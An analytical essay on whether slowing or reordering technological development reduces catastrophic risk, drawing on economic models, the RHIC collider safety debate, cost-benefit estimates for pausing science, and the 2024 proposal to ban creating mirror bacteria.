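Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their result applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which the hazard is A × x. A is technology, which in this example always makes the world more dangerous. The factor x falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is the time in years, because it represents policies and tools that make the world safer over time, however fast technology moves.

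Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, safety improves much faster than danger grows. The cumulative hazard over all future time is 0.02, so the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent. If A instead accelerates, growing as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. The probability of catastrophe is then 17 percent after 100 years and 46 percent after 1,000, and it approaches 100 percent over time.

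So the hazard has to fall to zero fast enough for the sum to level off. More importantly, the effect of a delay depends on whether safety advances with the rest of technology or with calendar time. Suppose the countermeasure in the opening example arrives in year 14 however fast other research goes, perhaps because it is a treaty that takes a fixed number of years to negotiate. Halving the speed of other research then moves the threat to year 20, after the countermeasure arrives, so there is no gap.

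The development time of most countermeasures probably depends partly on technological progress. A clinical trial takes a set time, but designing the vaccine may depend heavily on recent progress in biology. An assessor can check whether a slowdown would also slow each stage of development. A delay gives defenders extra time for the stages it wouldn't slow.

### Whether the danger will ever fall

The case for acceleration assumes that humanity is in a "time of perils" that will end if people survive it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that people have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. They concede that if technology has raised the hazard so far, the hope that it will start to lower the hazard may look naive.

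Assuming that every threat has a countermeasure is not enough to answer Thorstad. In the earlier example with two new threats a year, defenders countered every one, yet the total hazard slowly rose. For it to fall, new threats would have to become rarer, defenders would have to keep getting faster, or old threats would have to disappear completely.

If Thorstad's doubt is justified and the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed of development, but acceleration can make it happen sooner. A world that stays at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year lasts 1,000 years on average, whereas one that advances quickly to a permanent 1 percent lasts little more than 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in such cases. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubt therefore has a reason to slow down, even in a model designed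 to show why slowing down is a mistake.

#### How wealth might pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies will choose to be safer. They add a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard. When people are poor, extra consumption is valuable and the planner accepts the risk. As people get richer, each gain in consumption matters less and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety.

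Even if every new technology is dangerous in itself, the hazard can then rise for a while and later fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists find in pollution. Policy of this kind strengthens the case for acceleration because growth brings the safer years sooner, and because the prospect of a richer future gives the planner a reason to be more careful today.

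The paper illustrates this with a simulation in which technology grows at 2 percent a year and the hazard today is about 0.1 percent. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the probability of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Suddenly skipping ten years of development would raise this probability by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt at today's hazard would lower it by about 0.6 points. These effects are small for such large changes in the speed of all technology. They come from parameters that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose, some of them to make the curve easy to see.

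The result also depends on two assumptions about safety and its value:

- Society can always lower the hazard by keeping consumption where it is and spending all further growth on safety. This resembles the countermeasurability assumption with a price attached. If it fails, the only way to avoid catastrophe is to let consumption fall towards zero.
- The value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called γ, and survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which is in line with common estimates.

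In an earlier solo draft, Aschenbrenner was more cautious about the first assumption. He allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and research gives rapidly diminishing returns.

There is some evidence that wealth leads people to pay for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy is an example. But spending more on clean energy doesn't show that societies will spend enough to prevent a catastrophe, or do it in time. Rival states also have reasons to keep building dangerous weapons however rich they become, a problem a single planner doesn't face. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that current spending on prevention is far below what even a short-sighted planner would choose, and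 say that with policy that poor, the benefit of acceleration could shrink or even reverse.

### When the danger comes from advancing

If all the danger comes from taking new technological steps, a permanent halt is the safest choice, because nobody takes them. A delay doesn't reduce the total risk if the same steps are eventually taken. The economist Charles Jones compares technological development to Russian roulette, with each new technology a pull of the trigger. Ten pulls with a 1 percent chance of disaster each give a 9.6 percent chance in total, whether they take ten years or a hundred.

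This changes if steps are more dangerous when taken close together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard per year proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard per year but halves the number of years, so the total hazard stays the same. Going faster raises the total if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

The earlier queue example suggests that ζ might be above 1. With two threats a year and one team of defenders, the probability of catastrophe over 20 years was 11 percent. If the same 40 threats arrive over 40 years and the team keeps its capacity, it spends much less time with a backlog. The mean gap falls from 18 months to about seven, and the probability, counting only the open threats, falls to 4.7 percent. If the slowdown also halves the team's capacity, the mean gap grows to three years and the probability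 rises to 21 percent.

Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk, so the safest speed may lie in the middle. Suppose again that a technology has ten levels and a state hazard of 0.2 percent a year. This time the hazard from each step is 0.8 percent when the technology advances one level a year, and it doubles whenever the pace doubles.

| Years per level | Hazard from time spent | Hazard from steps | Probability of catastrophe |
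| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 19% |

A society that takes one year per level should slow to half that speed to minimize its risk of catastrophe. If it slows to a quarter of its original speed, the risk is the same as if it had not slowed at all, and if it slows to a tenth, the risk is about twice as high.

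In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. The table supports the first part of this conclusion, since the safest speed is above zero whenever there is any state risk. But it could still be well below the current speed. The model can't show whether the world is now moving faster or slower than its safest speed, which is an empirical question.

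Some readers have taken the argument much further. In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a newsletter for business executives, Web Smith wrote that a pause "merely increases exposure time" and that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. This is correct for a uniform pause when all the risk is state risk. But the paper that made the argument also includes the counterexample with calendar-driven safety and a section on transition risk, where the effect of acceleration is ambiguous.

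Safety policy also affects transition risk. Once society has begun to spend on safety, faster progress gives the planner a reason to spend more, so acceleration can lower total transition risk even if ζ is above 1. With the simulation's other parameter values, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 5. But in the simulation, society doesn't begin to spend on safety until the hazard peaks, about 25 years from now, and until then the threshold stays at 1. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the long wait is an unappealing feature of a simple model.) The higher threshold also assumes that one safety measure covers every experiment under way at the time. That fits monitoring sewage for new pathogens, but not protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

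### What people can learn while they wait

In the fourth row of the opening table, a delay was useless because defenders could learn nothing until the threat existed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a less extreme case, in which people learn about a technology partly by using it on a larger scale and partly by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. Expanding its use sooner brings the benefits earlier and helps people learn faster, but it risks spreading something harmful that nobody can withdraw.

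Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control a company that knows more than it does about a technology and cares less about the harm to others. They find that the best guarantee against the worst case comes from an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may expand the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap faster after good news and holds it steady after bad news. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows if its private information gives it reason to.

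Koh and Sanguanmoo's basic model is about learning, but they explain how to add countermeasures. In the extended model, a harmful technology becomes safe at some rate, for instance because somebody develops a vaccine, and large-scale use is assumed not to make this easier. Waiting then allows time for countermeasures as well as learning, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy. They don't estimate the rate, however, and if it is close to zero, waiting provides very little protection.

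A forum post, *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, separates three reasons for wanting a technology to arrive later. People may want a particular countermeasure to come first, development to proceed in small steps, or more time for laws and safety research in general. Readers of the post suggested biological examples of the first two. They said that cheap DNA printers should come after good systems for screening what people print, and that small steps would let people see how the first releases behave when genetic changes are designed to spread through wild populations.

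The reason for a delay determines how long it should last. A delay meant to let a screening system come first should end once that system is in use. If the purpose is to take smaller steps, a long delay may do harm. In the post's example, computer hardware keeps improving while AI software stands still, so when the software work resumes, progress could be much more sudden than it would have been without the delay.

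### Changing the order instead of the speed

Many people who accept these arguments conclude that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than their overall speed. *Differential technology development* means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this can work. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

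In the opening example, bringing the countermeasure forward from year 14 to year 11 has the same effect as delaying the threat by three years. Either way, the gap is one year and the probability of catastrophe is 1.0 percent. But funding the countermeasure doesn't require anyone to give up the benefits of the technology that poses the threat.

Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-distance sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas. He also connects the strategy to Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture*, the idea that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. If that is right, a delay can't keep a dangerous technology away forever, but it may still affect what protection people have when it arrives.

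Protective technologies can work in three ways. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as the locks on nuclear weapons did. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology, as vaccines do. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, like the chemicals that replaced those damaging the ozone layer. A general slowdown also delays substitutes, which prolongs the use of whatever they would have replaced.

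The strategy has conditions, and it can fail on any of them.

#### Knowing which technologies are protective

Somebody has to predict whether a technology will do more to protect people or to endanger them, a property Sandberg calls its *valence*. Such predictions have been badly wrong. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible, and he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to build a stealth bomber.

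A danger is easier to predict when it follows from the basic nature of the technology. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anybody had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, so that people can watch the early effects. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects.

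An error here can reverse the benefit. If a government speeds up research it believes is defensive, and the work brings the countermeasure forward by three years but the threat forward by four, the gap grows from four years to five and the probability of catastrophe rises from 3.9 to 4.9 percent.

#### Acting directly on the danger

A protective technology is more reliable if it acts directly on the problem. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop a customer from obtaining a dangerous sequence, whereas a general improvement in biological knowledge might help either defenders or attackers. There should also be a standard that most people accept for judging whether the technology works.

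The protective technology has to reach the places where the danger is, so it helps if it is cheap and simple. It must also be safe. Sandberg mentions organisms engineered with a different genetic code so that they can't exchange genes with wild ones. This could contain an accidental release, but the altered organisms might have an advantage over natural life, which their designers would have to prevent. Joy's objection to the nanotechnology shield was a more extreme version of the same worry.

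#### Being able to speed it up

The last condition is that money or effort can make the protective technology arrive sooner. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably reached their goals a decade or more sooner than they otherwise would have, but Sandberg considers them poor models because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in an arms race. Solar power is a better model. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total shipments, so early support made later panels cheaper. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 percent.

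Research tends to speed up most when it improves a technology that already works, or when few people have studied the subject. If defenders need entirely new tools, extra money may produce nothing in time.

Speeding up a defence has a practical advantage over holding back a threat because it doesn't need everybody's agreement. If ten organisations could fund a protective technology and each has an independent 20 percent chance of doing so, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will. If ten laboratories could each build a dangerous technology and each has a 95 percent chance of holding back, there is only a 60 percent chance that all ten will. Sandberg makes this point without the numbers, and adds that new funding usually meets less political resistance than a ban.

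Funding defences and delaying threats can also be combined. In a 2022 paper with Jonas Sandbrink and others, Sandberg included delaying or halting dangerous technologies in the strategy, and found that people can sometimes predict a technology's effects and change its timing. He and his co-authors presented the approach as one consideration among several in governing new technology. In the opening example, delaying the threat by two years and speeding up the defence by two would close the gap, although neither would do so alone.

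## Weighing the exposure against the cost of stopping

An assessor with a well-supported figure for the residual exposure, and good reason to think a delay would shrink it, may still need a rule for deciding whether the danger is too high. One rule is to compare the danger with a fixed limit. Another is to compare it with the benefits people would lose by stopping. A third is to consider what people could learn by waiting before they take a step they can't reverse.

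Engineered viruses make a good test case because the economist Matt Clancy has estimated both the danger and the cost of a delay. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), he estimated how much more dangerous life will become once small groups can design deadly viruses, which he assumes will happen around 2038. He derived the figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and experts disagreed widely.

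| Added danger each year | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that any one person dies | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |

### A fixed limit

The physicist Adrian Kent studied how other physicists had decided that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was safe. RHIC smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth.

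Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this wouldn't happen, and both added evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper bound on the risk under three sets of assumptions. Dar and colleagues based theirs on the rate at which astronomers see stars explode. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied such bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion.

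| Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, middle case | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Both groups at first presented their bounds as reassuring in themselves. Busza and colleagues wrote in their first draft that their weakest bound, about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their main bound allows a cumulative hazard of 1 over that time, or a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

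Kent argued that nobody would have let RHIC run if it were certain to kill 120 people. If society is averse to risk, a gamble that kills 120 people on average is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, so Dar's bound alone was not good enough. Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size is a standard way to compare a small chance of an enormous loss with a large chance of a small one, although the leader of a panel at the European laboratory CERN called the multiplication "absurd" in this case.

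Kent then compared the bounds with the rules for an ordinary hazard. British guidelines for nuclear waste sites required the yearly risk of serious harm to stay below 1 in 100,000 for the people most exposed, and operators were to keep reducing it until it fell below 1 in a million. An accident at such a site might kill about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so Kent divided the 1 in a million figure by a billion and got 10^(−15) a year. Dar's main bound is 2 million times higher than that.

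Counting future generations tightens the limit further. If Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, and each person lived 100 years, extinction would mean losing 10^17 lives. That is 10 million times the number alive today, so the limit falls to 10^(−22) a year.

These numbers depend on how far one can extrapolate a rule for waste sites. A limit of 10^(−15) a year allows about six millionths of an expected death worldwide each year, and no government could open a road under that standard. Kent's comparison with 120 certain deaths is more persuasive because it doesn't require that extrapolation.

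A bound is also different from an estimate. The Moon's survival rules out high risks but is consistent with a risk of zero, which is what current theory implies. The physicist Gary Feldman told The Harvard Crimson that weighing risks against benefits is useful only if the risk is above zero. That is fair if the theory is certain, but the physicists had offered the bounds as reassurance that didn't depend on the theory. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew their comments on what was safe and relied on the theory instead.

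Some people defended the bounds with an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes.

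The most important reply is that the risk must be weighed against the benefits. Kent partly agreed, accepting that RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves many lives and that even a small chance of this could outweigh a risk of 10^(−15). But the comparison with 120 certain deaths already includes the benefits, because people would have refused to accept those deaths even knowing what RHIC was for. Anyone who appeals to the benefits has to argue that the risk is worth taking, which is a different claim from calling it negligible.

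The risk from engineered viruses exceeds every one of these limits. Even the superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk is more than a billion times Kent's first limit and 1,600 times the asteroid test. Their estimate of each person's added chance of dying is twice the upper limit for people near a waste site. But a fixed limit is little help in deciding what to do about the risk. A regulator can refuse to license a waste site, but after a one-year pause in biology, the hazard would arrive a year later and be just as far above the limit. Only a lasting halt or a very good countermeasure would bring it below the limit.

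### Cost-benefit analysis

Counting the benefits requires putting a price on catastrophe. The American judge Richard Posner proposed one in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which applied cost-benefit analysis to colliders, asteroids, climate change and bioterrorism. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviewed the book. According to the opinion site Mises Daily, which ridiculed the idea, Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. At that price, RHIC's expected cost is $12 million under Dar's main bound and $6 billion under Busza's most cautious one. The price is also open to challenge, since it comes to $100,000 for each person then alive, while American agencies typically count several million dollars for each life a regulation saves.

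At first, Clancy avoided putting a value on extinction. He asked whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for one year. The pause would delay by a year the danger from engineered viruses, which he calls the "time of perils". It would also leave people permanently a little poorer and less healthy than they would have been.

His simplest version considers a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. Without the pause, the child spends an extra year in danger, with a chance d of dying. A death costs two lifetimes, because the grandchild would never be born, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. The benefits of that year of science come later and reach only the grandchild. Higher income improves the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125 percent, and longer life improves it by 0.261 percent. The two sides balance when

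2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

so the break-even danger is about 0.19 percent a year. Above that, the parent should want the pause.

The full model covers everyone in the world and adds delays. New science takes about 20 years to become technology and another 54 to reach the average person, while an engineered virus could spread everywhere within months. Clancy also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends no longer apply. Benefits 74 years away therefore get 22 percent of their full weight, while dangers 15 years away get 74 percent.

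These assumptions favour the pause, yet the break-even danger falls only to between 0.13 and 0.15 percent a year, depending on how the model treats health and population. To reach that level, new viruses would have to kill at least as many people every year as COVID-19 did in 2021. The experts' estimate of 0.0385 percent is less than a third of the break-even level, and the superforecasters' estimate is far lower. On the experts' figures, the danger removes about 30 percent of the value of science, but the remaining value is large.

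The verdict changes little if the time of perils starts next year instead of in 15 years. It depends more on whether pausing science can delay the danger at all. If scientists have already published the discoveries an attacker would need, a pause gains nothing.

Countermeasures further weaken the case for this pause. In Clancy's main model, the danger has no end date, so a later start means less time in danger. But if a countermeasure would end the danger, and the pause delayed the countermeasure too, the period of exposure would start later and last just as long. Clancy also points out that faster science might shorten that period.

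#### When extinction counts

So far the calculation assumes that civilisation recovers from every pandemic. Extinction would also destroy everything that might have come later, so the conclusion depends on how much that future is worth. Clancy measures it in years of present welfare, where one year is the welfare of everyone now alive over one more year.

In his more realistic model of health, the results imply that a year of science is worth about 11 days of present welfare on the superforecasters' figures, or 8 days on the experts'. This already subtracts the deaths from pandemics that civilisation survives. The pause is worthwhile if

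added chance of extinction × value of the future > value of a year of science

On the experts' figures, this holds if the future is worth more than 95 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters', it has to be worth more than about 19,000. (A simpler model of health raises the thresholds to 472 and 91,000.)

Many people would say that humanity has far more than 95 good years ahead, but a *discount rate* makes those years count for less. It is the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year it lies in the future. The table below uses Clancy's formula for the value of the future, with a constant population and incomes that grow by 1 percent a year. The rest of the more realistic model is unchanged.

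| Discount rate | Value of the future, in years of present welfare | Experts' figures | Superforecasters' figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 39 | Continue | Continue |
| 1% | 150 | Pause | Continue |
| 0.2% | 1,750 | Pause | Continue |
| 0.05% | 22,000 | Pause | Pause |

The lowest discount rate in the American government's 2023 guidance was 1.1 percent, for the most distant effects. Clancy sees little ethical reason to value future people less than present ones, which suggests a rate near zero. But humanity might die out anyway, which is another reason to discount. If we expect other dangers to end civilisation within a few centuries, there is less future for engineered viruses to destroy.

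Without discounting, remote possibilities dominate the calculation. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity will spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years would make the future worth far more than 19,000 years of present welfare, which would justify the pause under either group's figures.

Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. The participants who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. These are only indirect signs of accuracy, and the two groups did about equally well on the first questions whose answers became known.

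He puts the chance that the experts are right at 1 in 4, the chance that a pause could still delay the danger at 1 in 2, and the chance that faster science wouldn't bring safety sooner at 1 in 2. Multiplied together, these give about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. As Clancy admits, that doesn't settle the matter. A 6 percent chance of the experts' figure is still an added extinction risk of about 0.0014 percent, enough to justify the pause if the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present welfare. (This ignores the cases in which faster science makes extinction less likely.)

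Clancy declines to carry the calculation that far because he distrusts models so distant from historical experience. He recommends funding faster science and risk reduction as separate goals. That is sensible if separate policies for reducing the risk exist and work, which his model doesn't test.

### The value of waiting to learn

A delay can also give people time to find out how dangerous a technology is. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. This value is largest when one of the choices is irreversible.

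Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the more capable it is by then, the more harm it does. An industry should adopt it when

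gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if the industry is stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the chance per year that the harm appears if the technology is harmful, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The loss includes all future harm and the output the old technology would have produced.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20 percent, with λ at 5 percent a year and η at 50 percent. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is down to 8 percent, and after 40 it is 3 percent. Meanwhile, the new technology improves faster than the old one, which raises the yearly gain from adopting it. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, an industry where the harm would be twice its output should wait about 29 years before adopting it, and one where the harm would be five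 times its output should wait about 43.

Here, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the two waits lengthen to about 38 and 59 years. The waits lengthen because the technology's potential harm grows along with its capabilities, and because the long-run benefits are so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

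Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the result depends on their assumptions. If the harm would be smaller than the industry's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. Faster adoption can also be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse, so a good countermeasure could remove the reason to wait.

They also assume that people learn about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans challenged this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), which considers harms that come to light only through use, so that wider adoption reveals them sooner.

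Suppose that in each of two periods a technology brings a benefit of 1 and, if harmful, does damage of 3. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Ignoring what people might learn, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 33 percent. If people can learn from use and then withdraw the technology, full adoption is worthwhile up to 49 percent, because the first period shows whether it is harmful and they can stop before the second. If they can't withdraw it, immediate full adoption is best only below 21 percent. At 30 percent, the best choice is to start at about 60 percent of full scale.

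Gans was writing mainly about harms such as job losses and misinformation. Learning from use works much less well for a catastrophe, because the evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Waiting also works poorly if nothing reveals the danger in the meantime. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster gives a warning even when no industry has adopted the technology, but an engineered pandemic would not.

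Even when waiting helps, learning first isn't always best. Gan points out that safety research on an early version of a technology may lose value as the technology changes, while research on a later version may be more productive. If half of what people learn stays useful after each major advance, research done two advances early keeps only a quarter of its value. But delaying the research until the later version leaves the earlier ones unprotected.

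For engineered viruses, the irreversible step is publishing a dangerous method. That is a strong reason to hold back the method until people know more about it, but a weak reason to pause all science for a year, because the pause would also stop most of the research that could reveal the danger. People would learn little just by waiting a year. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a year without a disaster lowers the probability of harm only from 20 to 19 percent.

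### Who bears the risk and who bears the cost

All three rules become harder to apply when the people deciding are not the people at risk. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count only part of the harm they might cause. In one example, a firm counts the square root of the true figure, so it treats harm worth four times its output as worth only twice its output. With the slower-improving technology, society would want that firm to wait about 40 years, but the firm adopts it after about 29.

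A tax equal to the harm the firm ignores would correct this, but the government would need a separate rate for each industry. A single rate can slow adoption everywhere without changing which industry adopts first, and that industry may be the most dangerous. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date and letting the others choose freely.

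The dangers of science could also reach poor countries much sooner than the benefits. A pandemic could arrive within weeks, while Clancy estimates that new technology takes decades to spread from rich countries to the average person.

The level of risk worth accepting also depends on age. If everyone who survived the arrival of a risky technology would then live another 100 years, somebody who would otherwise have 10 years left would gain life expectancy as long as the risk of death was below 90 percent. Somebody with 60 years left would gain only if it was below 40 percent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to AI far more capable than humans. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, because those people will otherwise die. According to an introductory note, the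 paper leaves out the perspective on which the aim is to minimise existential risk. Future generations, who would lose the most from extinction, have no say in the choice.

At RHIC, the laboratory's managers chose the physicists who judged the collider's safety, and the rest of the world shared any risk. Kent proposed that society should agree on limits on acceptable risk before anyone plans a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should help decide whether it meets them.

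## Stopping research in biology, and when bans hold

In December 2024, 38 scientists proposed an advance limit like the one Kent wanted. They asked the world not to create *mirror life*, a kind of organism that nobody can yet make. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards it. Their warning is more credible because they were arguing against their own project, though they could still be wrong.

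### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution can't produce one because it works in small steps and can't reverse every molecule at once, so the threat will exist only if somebody builds it. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that building one would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) gives the same range of years.

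In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained why a mirror bacterium could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely respond to it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might not be able to eat it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

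#### Countermeasures that can't reach far enough

Adamala and colleagues considered several countermeasures against mirror bacteria, including mirror-image antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror-image viruses to attack the bacteria. They concluded that these were very unlikely to stop or reverse the spread. The main obstacle is scale. A hospital could give a patient a mirror antibiotic, but nobody could treat every forest, insect and wild bird, and the bacteria would keep evolving wherever treatment missed them.

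By the earlier formula, mirror antibiotics that were 90 percent effective but reached only 5 percent of the living things at risk would remove 4.5 percent of the danger. Inventing them ten years sooner would not change that figure. An assessor who asked only whether a countermeasure was possible would overlook the remaining 95.5 percent.

Safer designs have a similar weakness. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical not found in nature, much as Freitas proposed for factory replicators. But evolution or a laboratory mistake could undo the dependence, and Adamala and colleagues thought someone could fairly easily remove it on purpose. Other groups could copy the method and leave out the safeguard.

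#### What the scientists wanted to stop

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. These measures were meant to ensure that anyone trying to create mirror bacteria would face several difficult, expensive and slow steps.

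The proposed ban on creating mirror bacteria would allow other research to continue. Mirror-image molecules resist breakdown in the body, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs, and chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. Most work on synthetic cells could also continue. Researchers could still develop detectors and study how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules, because this defensive work doesn't require building the organism. This is the kind of targeted ban Freitas wanted, and it avoids his objection that bans stop people from developing defenses.

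#### Whether the danger is real

The obvious objection is that nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. The Week's *Mirror bacteria could pose major health risks* includes the comment that the risks are "very speculative" at such an early stage of research. Michael Kay, one of the 38, agreed that there was too little information for a definitive estimate, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. British scientific advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would also find less food than its competitors.

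Some direct evidence comes from experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that alert the immune system and did not reliably trigger antibodies. The rest of the argument is inferred from ordinary bacteria. To cause a catastrophe, a mirror bacterium would have to grow inside a host, survive outdoors and spread faster than it died off. If each of these had only a 10 percent chance, independent of the others, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000.

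Even that might justify a ban. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 outcome killed 1 percent of the world's population. By Kent's method, creating the bacterium would cause about 80,000 expected deaths. Unlike the pause in all science that Clancy studied, a ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice very little, because their main foreseeable use is to manufacture molecules that chemists can make in other ways.

Evidence about the risk of mirror organisms may stay weak, because the only conclusive test is to build one. Adamala and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do so, and said they would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that it was safe. Experiments on single mirror molecules could provide some of that evidence without the irreversible step of creating an organism.

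#### Official responses in 2025 and 2026

John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38, said that almost everyone agrees mirror life is a very bad idea. But Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. One difficulty is deciding where research should stop, since many steps towards a mirror cell are also useful for making drugs.

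Official bodies have so far mostly issued advice. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could have catastrophic consequences, and the World Health Organization judged such cells to be at least a decade away, according to kz24.news. In September 2026, specialists in synthetic biology, biosecurity and regulation met in Singapore to discuss the subject.

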